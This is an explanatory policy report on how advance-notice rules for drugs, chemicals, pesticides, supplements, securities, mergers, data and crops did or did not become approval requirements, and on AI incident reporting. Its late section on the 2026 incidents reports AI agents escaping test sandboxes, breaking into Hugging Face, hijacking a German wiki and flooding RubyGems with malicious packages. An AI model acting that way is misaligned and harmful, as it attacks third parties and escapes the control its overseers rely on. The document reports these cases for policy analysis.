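EPA first tried to speed up its reviews under the existing rules. Lee Zeldin, its administrator since January 2025, promised to clear the backlog. EPA's monthly figures show it finished reviewing 93 exemption applications from April to June 2025, up from 49 in the previous quarter. It finished 32 ordinary notices in both quarters. A year later, the chemistry council still reported that only applications through the low-volume route were progressing.

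EPA's authority to charge companies fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and its renewal gave the industry a larger opening to ask for changes to the review itself. By August the Senate was considering an overhaul of the act. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

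Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) wrote that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they raise money, but would probably not change the substance of the act. As of mid-November, a company that heard nothing from EPA still had to wait.

### A registration that officials could not refuse

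A separate law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, governed pesticides. It barred companies from shipping a pesticide across state lines until they had registered it with the Department of Agriculture. If officials thought the product or its label broke the law, they told the company what to correct. But if the company insisted in writing that no correction was needed, the department had to register the product "under protest" and send a warning.

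A company was therefore better off with an objection, which let it demand a registration, than with no answer, which left it without one. Despite its name, the 1947 registration worked mostly as a notice, because the government had to prove a violation after sale to get the product off the market.

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew public attention to pesticides in 1962, and the next year President Kennedy's science advisers recommended an end to registration under protest. After Congress abolished it in May 1964, officials could refuse a product, and the company had to show that the product met the law. The 1972 Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act raised the standard by requiring a pesticide to work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs harm against benefits. The act also covered sales within a single state and let EPA, which had taken over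 the programme in 1970, control how people used pesticides.

Only the 1964 change turned notice into approval, by removing companies' right to go ahead over the agency's objection. The better-known 1972 law tightened a system in which companies already needed approval.

### Europe asked for more data and kept the default

The European Community adopted its own notice rule for new chemicals in September 1979, in Directive 79/831/EEC. A company had to notify a national authority at least 45 days before it put a new substance on the market, and it could go ahead if the authority didn't object. The wait was half as long as the American one, but the company had to submit a basic set of test results for any substance sold in amounts of a tonne or more a year. To check its models in 1993, EPA compared their predictions with data that companies had sent to European authorities.

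The directive exempted the roughly 100,000 substances already on the market. By 2001 companies had notified only about 2,700 new ones. Companies had to test only a small fraction of the chemicals in use, and the exemption gave them a reason to stick with old substances that nobody had tested.

REACH ended that distinction in December 2006. With some exceptions, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it, and larger volumes require more data. The European Chemicals Agency then has three weeks to check whether the file is complete, but it does not judge the quality of the data. If the company hears nothing in that time, it may start making or importing the substance.

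The EU requires permission only for substances of very high concern that it has placed on a special list. After a cut-off date, a company can't use a listed substance without an authorisation. To get one, it has to show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Even then, a company that applied in time may keep using the substance while it waits for a decision.

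| Rule | If the authority says nothing | Burden and standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| US chemicals, 1976 | The company may start after 90 days | EPA must justify a restriction; the company hands over the data it has |
| US chemicals, 2016 | The company must wait | EPA must make a finding; too little information leads to an order |
| US pesticides, 1947 | The company must wait, but can insist on registration after an objection | The government must prove a violation after sale |
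| US pesticides, 1964 | The company must wait | The company must show that the product meets the law |
| US pesticides, 1972 | The company must wait | The company must show no unreasonable harm, weighed against benefits |
| EU new chemicals, 1979 | The company may sell after 45 days | The company supplies basic tests from one tonne a year |
| REACH registration, 2006 | The company may start after three weeks | The company supplies data that grow with volume |
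| REACH authorisation, 2006 | A company that applied in time may continue; others must stop | The company must show adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative |

The American reform changed what happens when the agency doesn't respond to a notice, but it still lets a company file one without running new tests. REACH did nearly the opposite for most substances by requiring far more evidence without making companies wait for officials to assess it.

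## Which advance-notice rules stayed as they were or were relaxed?

Some notice rules have lasted for decades without turning into approval requirements, and governments have relaxed or abolished others. Looking only at drugs, medical devices and industrial chemicals can give the mistaken impression that notice rules naturally end in approval.

| Subject of the notice | If the authority says nothing | What the authority must do to object |
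|---|---|---|
| New supplement ingredients (US, since 1994) | The company may sell after 75 days | Prove in court that the product is unlawful, or ban the ingredient by rule |
| Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (US, since 1958) | The company may sell, and need not file at all | Show that experts don't generally recognize the use as safe |
| Public offerings of securities (US, since 1933) | The registration takes effect on the twentieth day, unless the company has postponed it | Issue a stop order over false or missing information |
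| Large mergers (US, since 1976) | The companies may usually close the deal after 30 days | Persuade a court to block it |
| Processing of personal data (EU, 1995 directive) | The firm could usually start once it had notified | Use the powers that national law provided |
| Field tests of modified crops (US, 1993 rule) | Unclear, though officials were supposed to answer within 30 days | Deny the notice and require a permit |

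### A supplement rule that never covered ephedra

Congress first required advance notice for dietary supplements on October 25, 1994, after supplement makers and their customers had campaigned hard against stricter regulation. The requirement applies only to ingredients that were not on the American market before October 15, 1994, according to FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide*. Under the U.S. Code's *New dietary ingredients*, a supplement containing a new ingredient counts as adulterated unless there is evidence that it "will reasonably be expected to be safe" and the company notified the FDA at least 75 days before sale. The 75-day period was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Requirement for premarket notification*.

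The company therefore needs evidence of safety, but it doesn't need the FDA to agree. If the agency stays silent, the company may sell. If the agency replies that the evidence is too weak, it warns the company that selling risks enforcement, but the reply doesn't itself forbid the sale. In court, the government has to prove that the supplement is adulterated.

This arrangement survived the controversy over ephedra, a stimulant herb that people took to lose weight or improve their athletic performance. By 2003, regulators had received reports of about 155 deaths among users, and that February the death of Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, made front-page news. But companies had sold ephedra before October 1994, so they never had to notify the FDA about it, and an approval rule for new ingredients wouldn't have stopped it either.

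The 1994 law also let the FDA ban a supplement that posed an unreasonable risk, but using this power against ephedra took years. The agency first proposed limits on ephedra in 1997, withdrew most of them in 2000 after criticism of its evidence, and banned it in February 2004. A manufacturer persuaded a federal judge in Utah to overturn the ban in part, but an appeals court upheld it in August 2006. The ban removed ephedra from the market, which left less reason to rewrite the rule for new products. Later in 2006, Congress required companies to report serious harm from supplements.

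When Congress revisited the notice rule in January 2011, it kept the 75-day period and ordered the FDA to explain within 180 days which ingredients count as new and what evidence of safety they need, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The FDA published a draft that July and, after strong objections from the industry, replaced it with another in 2016. The companies were organised, which helps explain why the rule stayed light. But ephedra is weaker evidence that the rule is durable than it first appears, because the notice had not failed in that case.

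### Food ingredients that need no notice

An ingredient that people already eat in a chemically unaltered form can go into a supplement without a 75-day notice. A company can often add an ingredient to food without notifying the government.

In 1958 Congress required companies to prove a food additive safe and wait for a regulation permitting its use, but it exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for their intended use (GRAS substances). FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) gives vinegar, baking powder and many spices as examples, and notes that the food industry supported the 1958 law. The exemption also covers new substances. A GRAS ingredient must meet the same safety standard as an additive, but the company may judge for itself whether its ingredient qualifies and does not need an official to review that judgment.

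Many companies asked for the government's view anyway. At first they wrote to the FDA for informal opinion letters. From the 1970s they could petition it to affirm that a substance was generally recognized as safe (GRAS), but each petition required a lengthy rulemaking. In 1997 the FDA proposed replacing these petitions with a voluntary notice, a lighter procedure meant to let it review more substances, and more important ones. It made the change final in August 2016. The agency promised to answer each notice within 180 days, or 270 at most.

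The current attempt to make the notice compulsory began on March 10, 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore a rule. A draft reached the White House budget office in December 2025, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS*. HHS announced the proposal in its *Fact Sheet* on August 10, 2026, and FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) appeared in the official record the next day. The public has until December 9 to comment.

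In support, the FDA cited products it had learned about only after they were on sale or had apparently harmed someone. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) lists stevia leaf extracts, caffeinated alcoholic drinks, the cannabis compound delta-8 THC, the herb ashwagandha and tara flour. In 2022, hundreds of people said a frozen lentil dish containing tara flour had made them ill.

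Even so, the proposal is an unusually mild form of advance notice. A company could start selling a new ingredient before it filed, and keep selling while the FDA reviewed the file. The memo by Hahn, Fawell and Hannah (2026), in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*, sets out the clock:

1. The FDA takes up to 45 days to decide whether the submission is complete enough to file. The company meets its duty only when the agency files it.
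2. The FDA then has 180 days to evaluate the substance, with up to two extensions of 90 days each.
3. If the FDA finds the evidence insufficient, the company has still met its duty to notify. But the agency would weigh that finding when it decides whether the ingredient is an unapproved additive, which it can remove from sale.

For products already on the market, companies could file a short form without the underlying safety data within a year of the rule taking effect. The general duty would begin after 18 months. Hahn and colleagues point out that the proposal doesn't make it an offence to sell without filing. The FDA says only that it would consider a missing notice when choosing which ingredients to review first.

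The main reason for this restraint is the statute. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges it has no authority to require approval for GRAS substances. Even the duty to notify may be open to legal challenge. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* mentions commentary that the agency has no statutory authority to require notices. To justify requiring them, the FDA relies on its duty to police unapproved additives and its general power to make rules for efficient enforcement. Hahn and colleagues think it is an open question whether courts would accept that justification.

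Industry has less to fear from the proposal than its title suggests. The FDA's economic analysis, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, estimates the cost at about $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year, depending on how future costs are discounted. Just Food reported that Robert Moskow, an analyst at TD Cowen, told clients the rule was "relatively accommodative to the food industry". Organic Consumers also considers the proposal mild. Its *TAKE ACTION BEFORE DECEMBER 9* calls it "a huge disappointment", because the group wants the FDA to approve each new ingredient before anyone eats it.

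Kennedy would also like to go further. At the launch he asked Congress to give the FDA more authority, so people who see notice as a first step can fairly cite him. FDA officials were more cautious at a webinar in October, where they stressed that qualifying ingredients would stay exempt from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The agency can try to add a notice requirement through its own rules, but only Congress can end the exemption.

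### Selling shares without a verdict on them

The Securities Act of May 27, 1933 followed the crash of 1929, a much larger disaster than any involving food ingredients. Investors had lost fortunes, many of them on securities whose sellers had told them little or nothing. An early draft would have let officials revoke the registration of businesses they judged unsound, but Congress chose to require disclosure instead.

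A company that wants to sell securities to the public files a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Under the U.S. Code's *Taking effect of registration statements and amendments thereto* (2019), the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agrees. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2019) provides that a statement taking effect doesn't mean the SEC has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to" the security. A seller who tells buyers otherwise breaks the law. A company with a hopeless business plan may sell its shares if it describes the plan honestly. Congress has left the section on unlawful representations as it was in 1933.

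The SEC does have the power to stop sales by suspending a registration that contains a false statement or omits an important fact. Companies have tried to avoid suspension by withdrawing their registrations first. OpenJurist's *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a 1959 appeals court ruling, describes how a registrant named Jones asked to withdraw on the nineteenth day, one day before the statement took effect. The SEC refused and began stop-order proceedings. Jones won in the Supreme Court, but Columbia General lost when it relied on that precedent.

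Instead of letting the twenty days run out, most companies file with a clause that postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the registration effective. This gives them time to answer the staff's questions and set a price at the last moment. Drug companies waited for reviewers in a similar way before 1962, but those reviewers asked whether the product was safe enough to sell, while SEC staff ask whether the company has told investors enough.

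Companies can also choose not to wait for the SEC. During the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, when the SEC had too few staff to process offerings normally, the business-travel company Navan left out the postponing clause and went public after twenty days. The default rule that allowed this was still in force after more than ninety years, though hardly anyone had been using it.

Some American states required officials to judge an investment's merits before allowing its sale. In 1980 Massachusetts barred ordinary investors from buying into Apple's first public offering because it considered the shares too risky. In 1996 Congress ended this state review for securities listed on the major national exchanges. For these offerings, the permission requirement ended and the disclosure rule that had existed alongside it remained.

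Large scandals have since led Congress to tighten disclosure rules without adding an approval requirement. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a new overseer for auditors in 2002 and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. After the financial crisis of 2008, it tightened the rules on banks and derivatives. Neither reform required the SEC to decide which shares were good investments. The SEC's stop power probably helped keep disclosure from turning into approval, as did private lawsuits, since the 1933 law lets buyers sue over false registration statements. It also matters that the harm is financial, because investors can accept a known risk in return for a lower price. That trade is less appealing when the risk is being poisoned by a medicine.

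### Thirty days before a merger

On September 30, 1976, Congress required companies planning large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department first (U.S. Code, *Premerger notification and waiting period*, 1997). It added a waiting period because a merger can be hard to undo. After El Paso Natural Gas acquired a rival pipeline company in 1957, the government needed about 17 years of litigation to separate them.

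Both sides file, and neither may complete the deal until the waiting period ends. That period is 30 days for most deals and 15 for cash tender offers, which are direct offers to buy shareholders' stock, according to Legal 500. To investigate further, officials can demand more documents through a "second request", which normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied.

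A second request can delay a deal for many months, and companies often promise not to close until officials have finished. But the companies can force a decision by handing over the documents, which starts the last waiting period. When that period ends, officials must either let the deal proceed or go to court and show that it is likely to harm competition. They will probably lose if they can show only that its effects are uncertain. The EPA faced a similar problem with new chemicals under the 1976 rules, but the antitrust agencies have found their power easier to use. They concentrate on a small share of deals, and the threat of a lawsuit often leads companies to sell part of the business or abandon the deal.

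Congress's first significant changes to the merger notification law took effect on February 1, 2001, according to an unofficial edition of the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*. Congress raised the basic reporting threshold for deals from $15 million to $50 million, with later adjustments for economic growth. Filings fell from almost 5,000 in fiscal year 2000 to about 1,200 in 2002, though a slump in mergers caused some of that drop. The same law also strengthened the review process by giving officials extra days to study the documents from a second request.

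No merger has produced public outrage comparable to the outrage over thalidomide. The damage is usually a higher price or a product that nobody develops, and customers can't easily trace either to one deal. This lack of visible harm explains much of why the rule has been stable. Officials haven't needed a right to withhold permission because they already have time to sue before a deal closes, while the companies are still separate.

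### Why Europe stopped asking firms to notify data processing

The European Union's 1995 data-protection directive required organisations to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer. The authority entered the details in a public register. Countries could allow exemptions and simpler forms. They had to check the riskiest kinds of processing in advance, but an organisation could start most other processing once it had filed.

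This notification duty may have been manageable when fewer organisations kept computer records. By the 2010s, nearly every business processed personal data, and officials could learn little from the register about which businesses deserved attention. When the European Commission proposed abolishing the duty in January 2012, it estimated that notices cost businesses €130 million a year.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted on April 27, 2016, dropped the general notification duty when it began to apply in May 2018. The regulation explains, in GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, that notification created burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". It calls for procedures that focus on processing likely to pose a high risk.

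An organisation planning such processing must now assess the risk itself. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain without further precautions, the organisation must consult the authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give advice and can extend this by six. Europe thus kept advance notice only for a small group of difficult cases.

Abolishing the general notice did not weaken data-protection law overall. The same regulation introduced fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and gave every national authority the power to ban processing. Legislators abolished the notice even though Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance had increased pressure for a tough law during the negotiations. The abolition benefited officials, who had better uses for their time, as well as a powerful industry that disliked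 the cost.

In 2018, Britain ended the duty to notify its data regulator. Notification fees had funded the regulator, so the government replaced them with a separate annual fee for most organisations that process personal data. These organisations still have to give the regulator some basic details when they pay.

### Modified crops and a court that brought notice back

From 1987, the US Department of Agriculture required a permit to import, move or field-test a genetically engineered plant that might be a plant pest. In 1993 it let developers of six common crops, including corn, cotton and soybeans, notify it instead, as long as they followed standards for keeping the plants contained. In 1997 it extended this option to most other plants.

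The new procedure cut the target for answering a field-test application from 120 days to 30, which the department justified by its experience with earlier tests. But officials were supposed to acknowledge each notice, and if they denied it, the developer had to apply for a permit. The rule did not clearly allow a developer to plant if the acknowledgement never came. Despite its name, the procedure was closer to quick approval under standard conditions than to the merger rule.

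Notification remained in place after an expensive accident. In August 2006, officials announced that traces of an experimental Bayer rice had turned up in the commercial supply, several years after its field tests had ended. Foreign buyers restricted imports of American rice, and prices fell. In the 2008 Farm Bill, Congress told the department to act on the lessons of such incidents but did not abolish notification. No one had shown that the rice made people ill, and farmers could recover their losses through the courts. In 2011, Bayer agreed to pay them up to $750 million.

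In 2003, after a company's pharmaceutical corn had contaminated soybeans in Nebraska, the department went back to requiring permits for plants engineered to make industrial compounds. It could tighten the rule for one kind of crop without changing it for the others, as the FDA later did with surgical mesh.

In May 2020, the department replaced the whole system in what Morrison Foerster's *An Insecure Future* (2024) describes as an attempt to streamline oversight. It exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. For plants that remained regulated, it abolished notification and required permits. As a result, some developers no longer had to file anything, while others needed permission again.

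Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. The judge found that the department had not properly explained why it dropped concerns it had raised during nearly 15 years of reform attempts, according to Mondaq's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. It had also failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for plants that resembled conventional ones. The department won on other points, including a claim based on the 2008 Farm Bill, according to National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs*.

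The judge did not apply the ruling retroactively, partly because the department had already exempted at least 99 plants. For new cases, officials had to restore the old system. They restarted permits on January 8, 2025, notifications on February 7 and petitions to free a plant from regulation on March 3, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* by APHIS, the department's plant and animal health service. A rule of June 16, 2025 restored the earlier text, according to PolicyRisk.

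The ruling tightened the requirements for some crops and loosened them for others. A developer whose new plant would have been exempt under the 2020 rule might now have to get a permit or file a notice. A developer of regulated corn, which had needed a permit since that rule, could again use the quicker notification process. The department had relaxed the rules without going to Congress, which made the change faster to adopt and easier for a court to undo.

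## Does incident reporting on its own lead to licensing?

The American record suggests that incident reporting on its own rarely leads to licensing. Data-breach laws, the Toxics Release Inventory, the 2022 cosmetics law and the federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles all began without an approval requirement, and none has become a licensing system. The inventory came closest, because its figures helped pass a law that required large polluters to hold permits.

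Advance notice is much easier to turn into licensing than incident reporting is, though people who predict escalation often group the two together. With advance notice, the authority already has a file and a date before sale, so a legislature only has to change what happens when that date passes. Congress did this for medical devices in 1990 by redefining one phrase. To turn incident reporting into licensing, a legislature has to create an application, a standard for judging it and a staff to apply that standard.

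### Drugs and devices: the check before sale came first

The 1962 drug amendments introduced approval and the duty to report harmful effects together. The 1976 device law set up checks before sale and let the FDA create a reporting system, but manufacturers didn't have to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions until December 1984. Neither reporting duty came first, so neither can have caused the original check before sale.

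Device reports could have contributed to the 1990 change, but much of what Congress heard was that reports weren't arriving. For *Medical Devices* (1986), Congress's auditors at GAO asked a national sample of hospitals about problems that ten types of device had caused in 1984. More than a third of the problems could have caused death or serious injury, but the hospitals had reported almost none of them to the FDA. They had told someone outside the hospital about only half, usually the manufacturer or distributor. GAO expected the new reporting duty on manufacturers to help only slightly, because manufacturers couldn't pass on what hospitals never told them.

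Many manufacturers didn't report either. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about a quarter of the companies the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990) examined a home monitor that warns when a patient stops breathing. Its manufacturer had 82 complaints on file, 70 of which gave a patient's death as the reason for returning the device.

GAO's *Medical Devices* summarizes testimony in which the auditors criticized both this reporting system and the FDA's practice of clearing devices because they were similar to old ones. The FDA had no dependable way to find dangerous products because it checked little before sale and received little information afterwards. The 1990 law addressed both weaknesses by reversing the default for notices and requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working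 days.

Manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports with the FDA in fiscal years 1991–1994 as in the previous four years, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), but the agency struggled to use them. It gave priority to deaths and serious injuries and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years, though these could have warned it before anyone was hurt. Hospitals and other facilities also failed to report about 5,000 deaths that the FDA learned about from manufacturers.

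### Breach notices in every state

California's data-breach law, which took effect in July 2003, required organizations to tell people when someone had obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. ChoicePoint first notified only Californians, because no other state required a notice. Officials elsewhere objected, and dozens of states soon passed similar laws. Alabama was the last state to pass one, in 2018.

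The laws spread quickly without turning into requirements to get permission. Some states added security duties, such as the written security programme that Massachusetts has required since 2010. Vermont and California later made data brokers register, but they register by filing and paying a fee. In 2006, federal officials imposed a $10 million penalty on ChoicePoint under an existing consumer-credit law. A company still doesn't need a general licence to hold personal data in the United States.

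A breach notice is useful even if officials do nothing with it, because it goes to the people affected, who can freeze their credit or sue. A licence would also be hard to design for something nearly every business does, as Europe found with its general duty to notify data processing.

### Bhopal and the pollution figures

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In August 1985 a leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in October 1986 with a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals. The law created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires many industrial facilities to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. The inventory covers routine pollution as well as accidents, so it is broader than an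 incident-reporting system.

The first national figures, published in 1989, showed that plants had released more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. Most of this pollution was legal. Monsanto had already promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the next decade. Companies estimated their own releases, so part of that fall may reflect changes in how they made the estimates.

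The figures also helped supporters of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants in twenty years, and the amendments listed 189. They also required large sources of pollution to hold operating permits. This is the best American example of reports helping to produce a permission requirement, but the connection is weak. Much of the act was a response to acid rain and smog, and large new plants already needed permits before construction. The operating permits mainly gathered a plant's existing limits into one enforceable document, and a plant that applied on time could keep running while its application was pending.

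The inventory itself is still a reporting rule. EPA let more facilities use a shorter form in 2006, and Congress reversed that change in 2009.

### Cosmetics and automated cars

The cosmetics law of December 2022 followed complaints about WEN hair products. The FDA had received 127 reports directly when it learned that the companies behind the products had received more than 21,000 complaints. Since December 2023, companies have had to report serious harm within 15 business days. The same law required them to register their facilities, list their products and keep evidence of safety, but not to get approval before sale. It also let the FDA order recalls of dangerous cosmetics, so the agency can act on a bad report without a licensing system. The law is too recent to show whether Congress would add licensing after a disaster.

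In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. The regulator used the reports in its investigations, including one that ended with Tesla recalling about two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. It loosened the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash and no longer have to report some less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

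One robotaxi company did lose its permission to operate during this period. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, which it could do because it had required permits for testing automated cars since 2014. The federal government had no comparable permit to suspend, and it fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.

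### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has had licences since the 1920s and a confidential reporting system since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their company, but no one had warned other airlines.

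Pilots and controllers now send reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone and removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can impose penalties, but it generally waives them for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Licensing was already fifty years old when the reporting system began, so the system can't have produced it. The licence helps the reporting system, because a pilot who might otherwise face suspension values the waiver. AI developers have no licence to lose, so a similar waiver would have to protect them from something else, such as fines. LawAI suggests a milder version for Europe, in which the Commission would treat developers that report every incident as acting in good faith.

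### Reports can help either side

Reports can supply evidence for stricter rules, as the pollution figures did. They can also show that companies are fixing problems, or that regulators can deal with them under existing powers. In the Tesla case, someone who wants driver-assistance software to require approval can point to the crashes, while an opponent can point to the recall.

When underreporting is so severe that a regulator hears about one problem in a hundred, neither the regulator nor the company can use the number of reports to prove whether a product is dangerous or safe. A rise in reports also doesn't necessarily mean that products have become more dangerous. Device reports nearly quadrupled in the early 1990s, but the new rules would have increased reporting even if devices had become no more dangerous.

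Missing reports can also become a reason for stricter rules, as happened with WEN and, to some extent, with devices in 1990. People are unlikely to be reassured by the few complaints a company passed on once they learn that it knew about thousands.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Duties to report AI incidents are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Incidents over the following year tested several of these duties, and most of those incidents happened during companies' own tests.

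| Incident | How it became public | What developers reported under a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; California says its law required no report |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems during tests | Anthropic disclosed it, starting on July 30 | Nothing under California's law |
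| OpenAI agents take over a disused German wiki, spring | Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 | OpenAI filed a report in the EU, on a date the Commission won't give |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a library of software packages, May | RubyGems' maintainers announced an attack; OpenAI's role came out later | OpenAI didn't report it to the AI Office |

The public first learned of these incidents from victims, researchers and the developers themselves, rather than from legally required filings. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose model had attacked it. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* reports that maintainers removed more than 120 malicious packages. In the German case, journalists at Reuters also established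 that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they spoke, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

California's emergency office didn't receive a confidential report about the Hugging Face break-in, though such a report can be useful even if the public never sees it. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the office said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar view of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Because nobody was hurt, the duty to report depended largely on whether the models' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a developer often can't know without an investigation. They object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so the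 duty to report shouldn't depend on a company already having it.

European law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-in happened during an internal test. LawAI reads the Act more broadly and points out that one of the two models involved was released during the incident. OpenAI's decision to report Hugging Face but not RubyGems fits either reading, since a company may report an incident without accepting that it had to. By September, lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the Act to cover models still in testing (MLex, 2026).

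Voluntary disclosure gave the public far more detail than California's law would have required. Under SB 53, a report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description. But OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. According to Mission Local, the researchers who were given access agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the break-in or fixed its safeguards.

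California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on November 16. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has disclosed a great deal and cooperated constructively. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so bringing it didn't require an AI licence or even an AI incident report.

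### What California did next

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying organizations that check AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but can't have prompted them. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

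California Governor Newsom then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, citing AI agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies. The order asked state officials for advice on putting independent auditors inside AI labs, verifying developers' reports, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a reportable incident. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI had also called for a stronger law.

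The officials' recommendations, published on November 18, went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and could order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The shutdown order would be a stop power, but the testing requirement would amount to approval only if developers had to pass before continuing. In December, legislators proposed stationing auditors inside the labs, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

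These proposals would be an escalation if California enacted them, but the evidence for them didn't come from incident reports. The state acted on news from other sources, and its reporting law had missed the most important case. LawAI's main remedy is to require developers to report a model's escape from its controls or an autonomous cyberattack even if nobody is hurt. That would give California much more information about dangerous models without making developers wait for permission.

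## What turned notice into approval, and how predictable was it?

Four of the eleven advance-notice rules in the table below turned into approval requirements, meaning that a firm could no longer go ahead if the authority did not respond. No single kind of event caused these changes. A famous disaster directly preceded only one of them, in American drug law. In all four cases, officials had struggled to act against products already on sale. But American supplement law has had much the same weakness for 32 years, and its notice rule remains in place.

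The table includes rules that let firms proceed after filing or without filing. It leaves out vaccines and British medicines, which started with a licence or an informal approval. A plus sign means the rule's default was still in force in December 2026, and a dash means the point is unclear from the histories.

| Regime | Starting rule | Years to escalation, or years survived | Trigger, or main shock | Stricter bill already drafted? | Agency already stretching its powers? | Industry position | Outcome |
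|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | 1938: 60-day wait | 24 | Thalidomide | Yes | Yes, to hold drugs back | Opposed | Approval |
| US pesticides | 1947: registration officials couldn't refuse | 17 | *Silent Spring* | Advisers had recommended one | – | – | Approval |
| US chemicals | 1976: 90-day wait | 40 | No single event | Yes | Tried, but a court stopped it | In favour from 2009 | Approval on modest evidence |
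| US devices | 1976: 90-day wait | 14 | Critical audits and a heart valve | In part | Yes, to let devices through | – | Clearance by comparison |
| EU chemicals | 1979: 45-day wait | 47+ | Untested older chemicals | – | – | – | Same default, much more data |
| US modified crops | 1993: notice instead of a permit | About 28+ | Stray corn and rice | – | Yes, to relax the rules | – | Permits again for industrial crops |
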